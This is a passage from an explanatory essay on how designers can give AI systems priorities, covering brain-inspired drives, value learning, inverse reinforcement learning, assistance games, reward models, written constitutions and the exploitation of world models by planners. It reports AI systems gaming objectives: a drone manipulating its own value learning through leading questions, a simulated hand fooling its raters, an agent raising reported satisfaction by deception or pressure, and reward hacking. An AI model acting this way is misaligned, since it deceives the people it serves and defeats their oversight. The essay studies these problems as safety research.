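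Other studies support the basic finding. In the three experiments of *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. When both drinks were removed, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the other. Reversing the rats' states reversed their preferences. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching change in dopamine neurons, which are closely involved in reward. The neurons' activity dropped below its resting level when normal rats tasted salt. In salt-deprived rats, salt produced peaks in activity that were larger than those for sugar.

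### When a need doesn't reach a plan

Byrnes compares the salt study with work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which thirst gave a different result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. A second group, which had earlier drunk the sugar water while thirsty with no lever present, pressed the lever much more.

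The first group of rats needed the drink and knew where it came from, but they didn't combine the need and the knowledge into a plan. Byrnes suspects that specific predictions such as "salt is coming" fade if even a few seconds or steps separate the cue from the outcome, while a general sense that something is worth doing lasts longer. The salt lever appeared immediately before the taste, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

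A finding from the same line of research supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when they were full, but then didn't open the flap to the food. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt no nausea until he saw it.

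A designer who copied this arrangement could end up with a machine whose built-in priorities strongly affect its next movement but have little effect on its plans for several hours ahead.

### Sympathy and its opposite

An inborn circuit can measure salt in the blood, but it can't directly measure another person's pain. Byrnes thinks the brain estimates it by reusing a predictor trained on its own feelings. While a child is paying attention to its own body, the predictor learns which concepts go with pleasure and pain. The child also learns that smiling goes with pleasure. When another person comes into view, an inborn reflex briefly draws the child's attention away from its body. The person's smile activates the concept of pleasure, the predictor responds, and a steering circuit treats the result as information about someone else.

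Learning has to pause during that moment. Otherwise the predictor would learn that a friend's pain usually comes without one's own, and it would gradually stop responding to the friend.

Byrnes then proposes a circuit that turns this information into a reward. In simplified form,

$$\text{reward} = f \cdot a \cdot q ,$$

where $q$ is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, $a$ is how important the encounter is, and $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose someone is in pain, with $q = -0.5$ and $a = 1$. For a friend with $f = 1$ the reward is −0.5, so the sight is unpleasant. For an enemy with $f = -1$ it is +0.5, which is pleasure at another's suffering.

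Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but he calls this circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". The evidence from animal behavior is inconclusive. Rats will free a trapped companion, but apparently only one they are friendly with. This fits the formula, but it would also fit a simpler rule in which rats find certain squeaks rewarding.

If this account of the circuit is roughly right, copying human social instincts would be a risky way to make a machine kind. The same circuit produces cruelty when $f$ changes sign, and Byrnes leaves much of what sets $f$ unexplained. Even when a friend is suffering, people can relieve their own discomfort either by helping or by staying away. Byrnes mentions people who burn out and leave jobs working with traumatized clients. A machine that found human pain unpleasant could likewise improve its score by avoiding places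 where people suffer.

### Objections to the clean division

Many researchers reject the premise that the cortex starts without content. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists among them the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition holds that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Others compare evolution to pretraining, and see a newborn's cortex as more like a trained network that experience then adjusts. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns from scratch, a view the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly endorses. The dispute matters to designers because if evolution built in some concepts before birth, it could have wired drives to them directly. Brains would then be a less useful guide to finding a concept in a network that began with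 random weights.

The steering subsystem isn't fixed either. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the relative strength of innate drives. Experience can too. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) reports that a single day of drinking strong salt water reduced an appetite it describes as innate, while a day of dehydration or salty food did not. Chen and Macosko reply that such changes resemble a program updating a stored variable, while the cortex adjusts its connections more like a neural network in training. That distinction is reasonable, but it means "innate" describes the rule that sets a priority rather than the resulting priority.

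The salt experiment doesn't show that the inborn rule is in the steering subsystem. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. When salt-deprived rats encountered the lever, the protein's level rose by up to 1,700% in the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem, and by more than 450% in a part of the midbrain that belongs to the steering subsystem. Byrnes places the rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem because his theory requires it. *Asterisk*, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

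### How far the comparison goes

The animal evidence shows that a general learner can have strong built-in priorities about things it has not yet learned about, but it is much weaker evidence that designers can get the outcome they want by building in priorities.

Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, but animals have no inborn signal that rewards leaving descendants. As *Asterisk* points out, such a reward would come too late to learn from. Animals get earlier rewards, for things such as food, warmth, play and sex. People who use contraception satisfy their sex drive without having children, the result that made the drive common. Chen and Macosko give other examples of drives that no longer have the results they used to, such as a taste for calories in a world with refined sugar. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, but the plants they eat respond to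 temperature, so as the climate has warmed, the migration has stopped coinciding with the plants' growth.

The results also vary a lot from person to person. According to Byrnes, some psychopaths seem to have almost no wish to be liked, so a brain can learn and plan well without it. A manufacturer could not accept that much variation in how its robots treat people.

Evolution also had far more trials than any engineering team. Chen and Macosko note that the common ancestor of all vertebrates, which lived roughly half a billion years ago, already had both subsystems. Since then, countless animals with badly tuned drives have died without offspring. Designers can run many trials in simulation, but only if they can simulate the people whose welfare is at stake. They also can't copy human social drives, because nobody knows the code for them.

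They could still borrow the method. Suppose the robot arm's gripper had a sensor that fired on contact with anything at skin temperature. A predictor could learn which numbers in the world model come before that signal, and the planner could use the prediction as a penalty. The arm would learn to distinguish bare hands from empty gloves without anyone labeling a picture. But it would need to touch some hands first, and it would also avoid cups of lukewarm tea and fail to protect artificial hands. Because the penalty would depend on a sensor reading, a capable enough planner might also find that wrapping the gripper in foam lets the arm hit hands without penalty.

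## Learning the priorities from people

Designers can write down some priorities, such as a speed limit for a robot arm, but nobody has a formula for others, such as not upsetting people. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so machines should learn them statistically. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly gave a man the photograph he had not chosen, and many of the men explained why they preferred it.

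Snap judgments about strangers' faces are weak evidence about whether people can state their priorities, such as that a hand matters more than a cup. Hibbard's comparison with translation is more persuasive. Programs built on linguists' rules translated poorly because language has too many special cases, and programs that learned from large samples of real text did better.

### An agent that is unsure what to want

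Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts without a single fixed utility function. It considers many possible ones and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid a) \sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

Here $h$ is a complete possible history of actions and observations, including everything so far. $P_1$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action $a$ now, and $P_2$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given the evidence in that history.

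*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this kind of agent with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone's workplace or home. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to the customer wanting the sandwich at work. Flying straight there scores 0.7 on average. Calling the customer would reveal the right location, and if the delay reduces the sandwich's value by a tenth, calling first scores 0.9. The drone therefore calls, even though nobody gave it a rule about asking.

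But $P_2$ depends on the whole history, including actions the agent took to influence the evidence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when this gives an agent a reason to manipulate its own learning. Suppose the drone loses half the sandwiches it takes to the office but always lands safely at the house. An honest call now scores $0.9 \times (0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1)$, or about 0.59. A leading question that always gets the answer "home" scores 0.9 if every answer counts as proof under $P_2$.

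If $P_2$ reflects the fact that everyone gives the same answer to the leading question, the drone learns nothing from the answer and scores only about 0.32. Armstrong also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. So designers can remove the incentive, but Dewey's formula alone doesn't, because they still have to write the rule that turns observations into beliefs about what people want.

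### Inferring a goal from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behavior as the evidence and estimates the reward behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists developed nearly the same mathematics independently. Both fields commonly assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

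$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{Q_g(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_g(a')/\sigma}} .$$

$Q_g(a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves goal $g$, and $\sigma$ measures how erratic the person is.

Suppose a colleague wants the cup either in the box or on the shelf, and the robot arm initially assigns the two goals equal probability. While on the phone, the colleague absent-mindedly nudges the cup four times. A nudge toward the real goal has a value of 1, a nudge the other way has a value of 0, and $\sigma$ is 1. The formula gives each nudge a 73% chance of going toward the real goal.

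| Nudge | Chance of it if the goal is the box | Chance of it if the goal is the shelf | Probability of the box afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the box | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Toward the shelf | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Toward the box | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Toward the box | 73% | 27% | 88% |

The arm doesn't need a perfect demonstration, since later nudges outweigh the one in the wrong direction. But its confidence depends on $\sigma$. If the designers had assumed a more careful person, with $\sigma$ at 0.5, the same four nudges would have given it 98% confidence.

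This method works at a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Travelers trade these things off every day, so their trips show a lot about how much each one matters to them. But people rarely choose between a cup and a hand, so the arm would learn little from watching them about how much more the hand matters.

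A learned reward can also be useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust mention a simulated test in which researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. A controller trained to match demonstrations failed completely, but a separately learned reward let the robot develop a new crawling gait.

That depends on finding a reward that carries over, and many don't. Even for a perfectly rational person with reward $r$, every reward of the form

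$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

leads to the same behavior. Here $p$ gives the chances of reaching each next state $s'$, $\beta$ discounts the future, and $h$ can be any function of the state. Suppose $h$ is 5 when the cup is on a tray and 0 otherwise, and a push always moves the cup onto the tray. Then $r_h$ gives nearly 5 extra points for pushing and takes 5 away when the cup leaves the tray, so the extra points cancel out. On a slippery table the same push knocks the cup to the floor. The arm still gets the points for pushing and never loses them again.

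Rawat and Rust list assumptions that narrow down which rewards could explain a person's behavior. Analysts can fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for walking away to zero. They can also observe the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which determines the reward up to a constant.

### Letting the person teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the reward it infers would try to get coffee for itself. They instead give the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward and leave it uncertain about what that reward is. The person and the robot play a cooperative game in which they share a payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. Researchers now usually call this an assistance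 game. The off-switch game examines how the robot's uncertainty can also give it a reason to let people switch it off.

In such a game, acting normally is often a poor way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot at first treats every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

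Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. A robot that takes this as an efficient demonstration concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's demonstration is then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

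For years researchers solved only very small assistance games, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A player can see the plan of a house, and the assistant has to work out what the player is building and help. A simulated player working alone took 200 building actions to complete 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lowered its score.

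Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. When the assistant made the walls too tall and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. The game's designers had already written the reward, though. It gave plus 1 for each correct change to a block and minus 1 for each wrong one, so the assistant had to learn which house the player wanted but not what made a house good.

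*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP equals NP, and most experts believe these two classes of computational problems are different.

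The guarantee requires that the assistant receive the true reward after every round and that earlier rounds not influence what the person wants later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without the second condition. An assistant that talks to people every day would probably violate that condition.

### Values and mistakes

All of these methods assume that people's choices mostly serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the behavior, $\pi = p(R)$. For every reward, some planner produces exactly the observed behavior.

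Here are four explanations of the colleague who mostly nudges the cup toward the box.

| What the colleague wants | How the colleague chooses |
|---|---|
| The cup in the box | Fairly well, with some slips |
| The cup kept out of the box | Fairly reliably the wrong way |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these movements | Perfectly |

All four explanations predict every future nudge equally well, so watching for longer doesn't help. Scientists usually choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner, and find that it favors the wrong explanations. The habit and movement explanations need only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines. The explanation with the opposite goal is the sensible one with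 two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a real person is longer because it has to describe many particular biases.

People can still tell when someone has made a mistake and when they did what they wanted, and they often agree about which it was. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and say that designers will have to build some of them into the system.

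Looking inside the person's decision process might help identify their goals. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose, so two opposite goals could explain the same call. If her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards, she wants the money, and if it estimates them from Bob's confident manner, she wants to flatter him. But this works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is as hard to find out for a brain as for a trained network.

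*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem persists even when the observer knows a lot about how someone learns. The paper's simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results. Suppose the user remembers every success correctly but remembers a quarter of all failures as successes. An option that works 60% of the time then seems to work 70% of the time. The user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options really do work that often, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two made them.

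Biechy and colleagues found a test for confirmation bias, in which people dismiss more failures the surer they are. The observer makes the user's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes. It also requires an assistant to spoil someone's results on purpose, which few people would welcome.

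In practice, analysts assume one unknown to infer another. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win and inferred their beliefs about where to serve. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that people's beliefs are accurate and infers what they want. If a colleague puts a cup in a box with no bottom, an observer who assumes the colleague knew the bottom was missing will conclude that they wanted the cup on the floor. Asking people what they want would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

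### Scores fitted to comparisons

Engineers can also ask people to judge results directly. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two results people will prefer. It gives each result a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become likely under

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} .$$

This is the earlier rule for imperfect choices, applied to two options. If people prefer $A$ 80% of the time, the two scores differ by about 1.39.

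In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used about 900 comparisons of short clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to define in a formula. OpenAI's announcement of the work also described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Raters' judgments are observations too, and Laidlaw and colleagues criticize this kind of training because it rewards an assistant for fooling its raters.

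Comparisons also give less information about importance than they seem to. If every rater agrees that a bruised hand is worse than a broken cup, the formula fits best when the gap between them is infinite, so the gap the network learns depends on when training stops. The data show which harm is worse, but not how many times worse. Engineers could estimate that ratio by asking raters about risks. If raters are evenly split between certainly breaking a cup and a 1 in 100 chance of bruising a hand, the bruise counts about 100 times as much as the broken cup.

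A language model can also write the reward as code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description, and GPT-4 wrote several candidate reward functions. The system trained a robot controller with each one, reported the results to GPT-4, and asked for better versions. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Engineers can read and edit such a reward. People still wrote the measure of success for each task, which the system used to choose between candidates.

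### Instructions and written principles

Typing an instruction is the easiest way to specify a priority. S-JEPA's robot arm did best with typed goals, although its training determined what the words referred to. An instruction also leaves out nearly everything the person giving it takes for granted, so developers have started writing down general priorities too.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train a language model on written principles. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and training makes the rewritten answers more likely. Then a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and those comparisons are used to train a reward model. People write the principles, but the comparisons depend on how a model interprets them.

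OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a prominent document of this kind. The version announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, which is close to Hibbard's argument about rules. The document still gives some order of importance, which comparisons alone may not supply, but it doesn't assign weights to the values, and training determines how a model balances them in each case.

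In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested how well written rules work for robots. They built a benchmark, ASIMOV, from pictures of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries, and measured how often models that could control a robot agreed with people about which actions were undesirable. The highest agreement, 84.3%, came from rules that a model had generated from the data and then amended to cover exceptions. These rules did better than rules written by people or no rules.

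Developers have since replaced the models in that test, so the comparison between kinds of rules is now more useful than the score. The comparison suggests that people can supply the general idea of a safety rule and let a machine work out the exceptions. But the benchmark tests only judgment, and a robot that correctly judges that it shouldn't hit a hand can still hit one if it doesn't detect the hand or can't stop in time.

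### Rewards from measured signals

David Silver, who led the development of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think human judgment limits what machines can learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that raters who judge an action before seeing its consequences can't reward a better idea if they don't recognize its value. They want rewards grounded in measurable effects, such as health readings, exam results, costs or energy use. People can contribute by reporting results. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an opinion of the recipe.

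A user would choose a goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination. People would need to give relatively little feedback because most of the information in the reward would come from the measured signals.

Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a powerful agent could raise any of these signals in ways nobody wants, including the user's reported satisfaction, which it could raise by deception or pressure. A penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects. Byrnes expects such an agent to become indifferent to people's welfare except where it affects its reward.

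Silver and Sutton's paper contains a partial answer. Their reward function can change, so if an agent told to make paperclips began to use up too much, signs of human concern could lead to a correction long before a catastrophe. They also point out that having to learn from the physical world slows the agent down, which gives people time to react. This defense is reasonable for a fitness coach whose advice leaves someone exhausted, because the user will notice and complain. It is weaker for an agent that can predict the complaint and prevent it, because the correction depends on feedback the agent has learned to influence.

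Despite his objection, Byrnes wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions. A reward function is a tiny part of a program, but changing its sign can turn a system that learns to win a board game into one that learns to lose it. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He thinks researchers have considered too narrow a range of reward functions, and hopes that studying how the brain produces compassion will suggest others. His proposal is less developed than his objection, since he has no working design.

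### What people still decide by hand

When a system learns its priorities from people, somebody still has to specify by hand whose behavior or opinions count. Hibbard makes this choice explicit in a two-stage design. The first system observes people and builds a model of them but takes no actions. The second system acts, and it scores each possible future using the modeled people's ratings of it from 0 to 1. The designers compile the list of people, and parents or guardians answer for young children.

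The designers also choose how to combine the ratings, a choice that can't be settled by data about the raters. Suppose three people rate one future at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first future has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.57. Hibbard also considers scoring a future by its lowest rating, following the philosopher John Rawls's idea that inequalities should benefit the worst off. The second future then scores higher, 0.5 to 0.2. But under this rule, someone who could never be satisfied would determine every score.

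Designers must also decide what counts as evidence and which goals are possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes, as is usual in assistance games, that the person and the robot both know the starting probabilities of the goals. Laidlaw and colleagues took their starting probabilities from a collection of houses. In Bayesian learning, a goal with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does, so an assistant certain that everyone wants a house would interpret the first arch of a bridge as part of a house.

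The evidence also has to be about a person, which again raises the problem of ontology identification. This is one reason Byrnes doubts, though he isn't certain, that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games are a step forward on the problems that worry him. In the Minecraft game, the program identifies the player's actions for the assistant. A robot arm's designers would first have to identify the colleague, then decide whether an accidental bump of the elbow counts as a choice.

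Finally, someone has to decide when learning stops. Hibbard's designers set the length of the observation period. They also have the acting system use the values people hold now, so that it can't improve its score by changing what people will want later. With a reward model, learning stops when the engineers freeze the network, and any mistakes it learned from the raters stay in it. Anyone who can supply evidence can influence a system that never stops learning, and so can the system itself. But if the arm stops learning in March, it will have no evidence about a colleague who joins in April and has an artificial hand.

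## When planning finds errors instead of good plans

A planner searches for actions that score well, whether people write the priorities or a network learns them. It scores the outcomes its world model predicts, so a plan can score highest because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Researchers call the second case model exploitation.

### How a longer search can do worse

Suppose the robot arm's planner draws plans at random. One plan in 100 gets the cup into the box and has a true cost of 1. The rest leave it on the table and have a true cost of 10. The world model predicts the right cost for 999 plans in 1,000. For the other one, it predicts a cost of 0 when the true cost is 10, perhaps because it predicts that the cup will pass through the cardboard. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

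| Plans scored | Chance that the chosen plan works | Average predicted cost | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 57% | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 70% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 9.6 |

At first, scoring more plans helps because the planner has to find one that works. After a few hundred, it has almost certainly found one, and more searching mostly adds chances to find a plan that the model is wrong about. The predicted score keeps improving the whole time, so it doesn't show when this happens.

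This problem can arise even when the errors are small. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. If every option is worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates averages 0.85 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. For the 61,000 sequences that RoboJEPA's planner scores, the highest would average about 4.3 if the errors were independent. Similar plans probably have similar errors, so the real figure should be lower.

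*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* calls a plan with a falsely low predicted cost a "hole". Overestimates do less harm, because they matter only if they make the planner miss the best plans. The paper proves that a model can have no error on its training data and still have a hole of any depth elsewhere. In its experiments, success rates varied by 14 percentage points between models trained from different random starting points, and one-step prediction error did not predict which models would do better.

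### Search rounds that lost good plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens in world models released by other researchers. They ran the usual planners and executed the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search, instead of only at the end.

The clearest case was Wall, a task where an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The world model was DINO-WM, and the cross-entropy method drew 300 plans per round and kept the best 30. The plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the standard 30, and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after round 11.

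Planning solved 122 of these problems in at least one round, but the final plan failed on 64 of them (52%). Tian and colleagues call this share the adversarial rate, after adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a network give wrong outputs. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. MPPI, the other planner they tested, averages the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

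| World model | Task | Lost by the cross-entropy method | Lost by MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWM | Reacher | 47% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM | Push-T | 8% | not tested |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

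Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. The large differences between tasks probably explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found almost no gap between predicted and true cost for the cross-entropy method, but a large gap for a planner that repeatedly adjusted its actions in whatever direction lowered the predicted cost fastest. They measured this on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method lost nothing, so its good results there are little evidence about other tasks.

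Tian and colleagues tried several scores for detecting bad plans so they could be discarded, but none was reliable. They measured how often each score ranked a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. The predicted cost did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best score reached 63%. The planner had selected these plans because their predicted futures looked like success, so those futures contained little sign of failure.

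On Wall, the researchers traced the trouble to a mistake in the training data. In the video frames the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates and had a normal validation error. The planner then found movements that were too large and whose effect on position the model underestimated.

People could have fixed that fault if they had known about it, but the failures on Cube are harder to rule out in advance. Only 3% of the planned actions there were outside the range of the training data, so the planner had mostly combined ordinary movements into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

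### Reading the movements back

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check the model's predictions against the planned movements. If the model predicts that the gripper will go from one place to another, the planned movements should produce that change. A small network, trained on recorded transitions, estimates the movement between two consecutive latent states. The planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalizes any mismatch between the estimated and planned movements. The researchers call this a round-trip check because it goes from movements to predicted states and back.

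The world models in the study predict one state for every five movements, and many sets of five lead to the same place. For example, five 1-centimeter steps to the right end in the same place as one 5-centimeter step to the right and four pauses. A network trained to recover each movement would predict something like the average, and the check would penalize good plans for differing from it. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five movements. On TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door, a network predicted the sums with an $R^2$ of 0.96 but scored −0.04 on single movements, no better than always predicting the average.

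The new cost of a plan $a$ is

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t} \big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat c$ is the old predicted cost, $g$ is the small network's estimate, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned movements in block $t$, $H$ is the number of blocks, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 9, while a good one has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, their new costs are 5.5 and 3.5, so the planner chooses the good plan. The check doesn't have to recognize bad plans in general. It only has to give them a larger penalty than the good plans for the same problem, by enough to outweigh the model's mistake.

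With the check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall, where planning took 0.2% longer, and from 64% to 79% on Cube, where it took 3.1% longer. Success for MPPI with JEPA-WM rose from 56% to 94% on Wall. To see why, the researchers executed 50 candidate plans from a single round. By round 20 of the ordinary search on Wall, only 44% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs, compared with 80% when the check was used.

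The check helped little on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques and their sum determines less of the outcome. Planners that had rarely lost good plans did not improve significantly, and some did worse in the test. JEPA-WM, for example, fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T. The planner also optimizes against the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds on Wall, success with the check dropped from 76% to 65%, perhaps because the longer search found plans that exploit errors in both networks.

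### Why almost any imperfect model is exploitable

Better training can remove particular errors, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some opportunity for exploitation nearly always remains. It defines a world model as exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the model ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

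$J_T$ is the average total reward under the world's true dynamics, and $J_{\hat T}$ is the average the model predicts. A model can be safe by this definition even if every average it predicts is wrong, provided it never reverses the order of a pair.

The main theorem concerns policies that assign probabilities to actions. It covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where every small change to those probabilities gives another policy in the set. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it gives every policy the same value or ranks all of them exactly as the real world does. The result still holds when considering only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets.

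The proof compares the effects of small changes to a policy. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. Raising the first by one small step adds 1 unit of real reward and raising the second adds none, but the model predicts a gain of 1 from each. Lowering the first by one step and raising the second by two then reduces the real reward by 1, while the model predicts a gain of 1. A change like this exists whenever the real and predicted rewards don't increase fastest in the same direction. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, they must agree for all policies because both reward functions are smooth, and the two functions then rank policies identically.

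The definition copies one for reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated objective but badly on the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions for the same world hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, but one that counts only the attic ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, when the owner would prefer the two rooms.

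Their theorem has the same form. On an open set of policies, a reward function that never reverses the true ranking must either be constant or rank all policies as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* obtains this result as a special case of its own theorem, since both concern disagreement between two ways of scoring policies. The paper's theorem needed a different proof because total reward depends linearly on the reward function but not on a model's transition probabilities.

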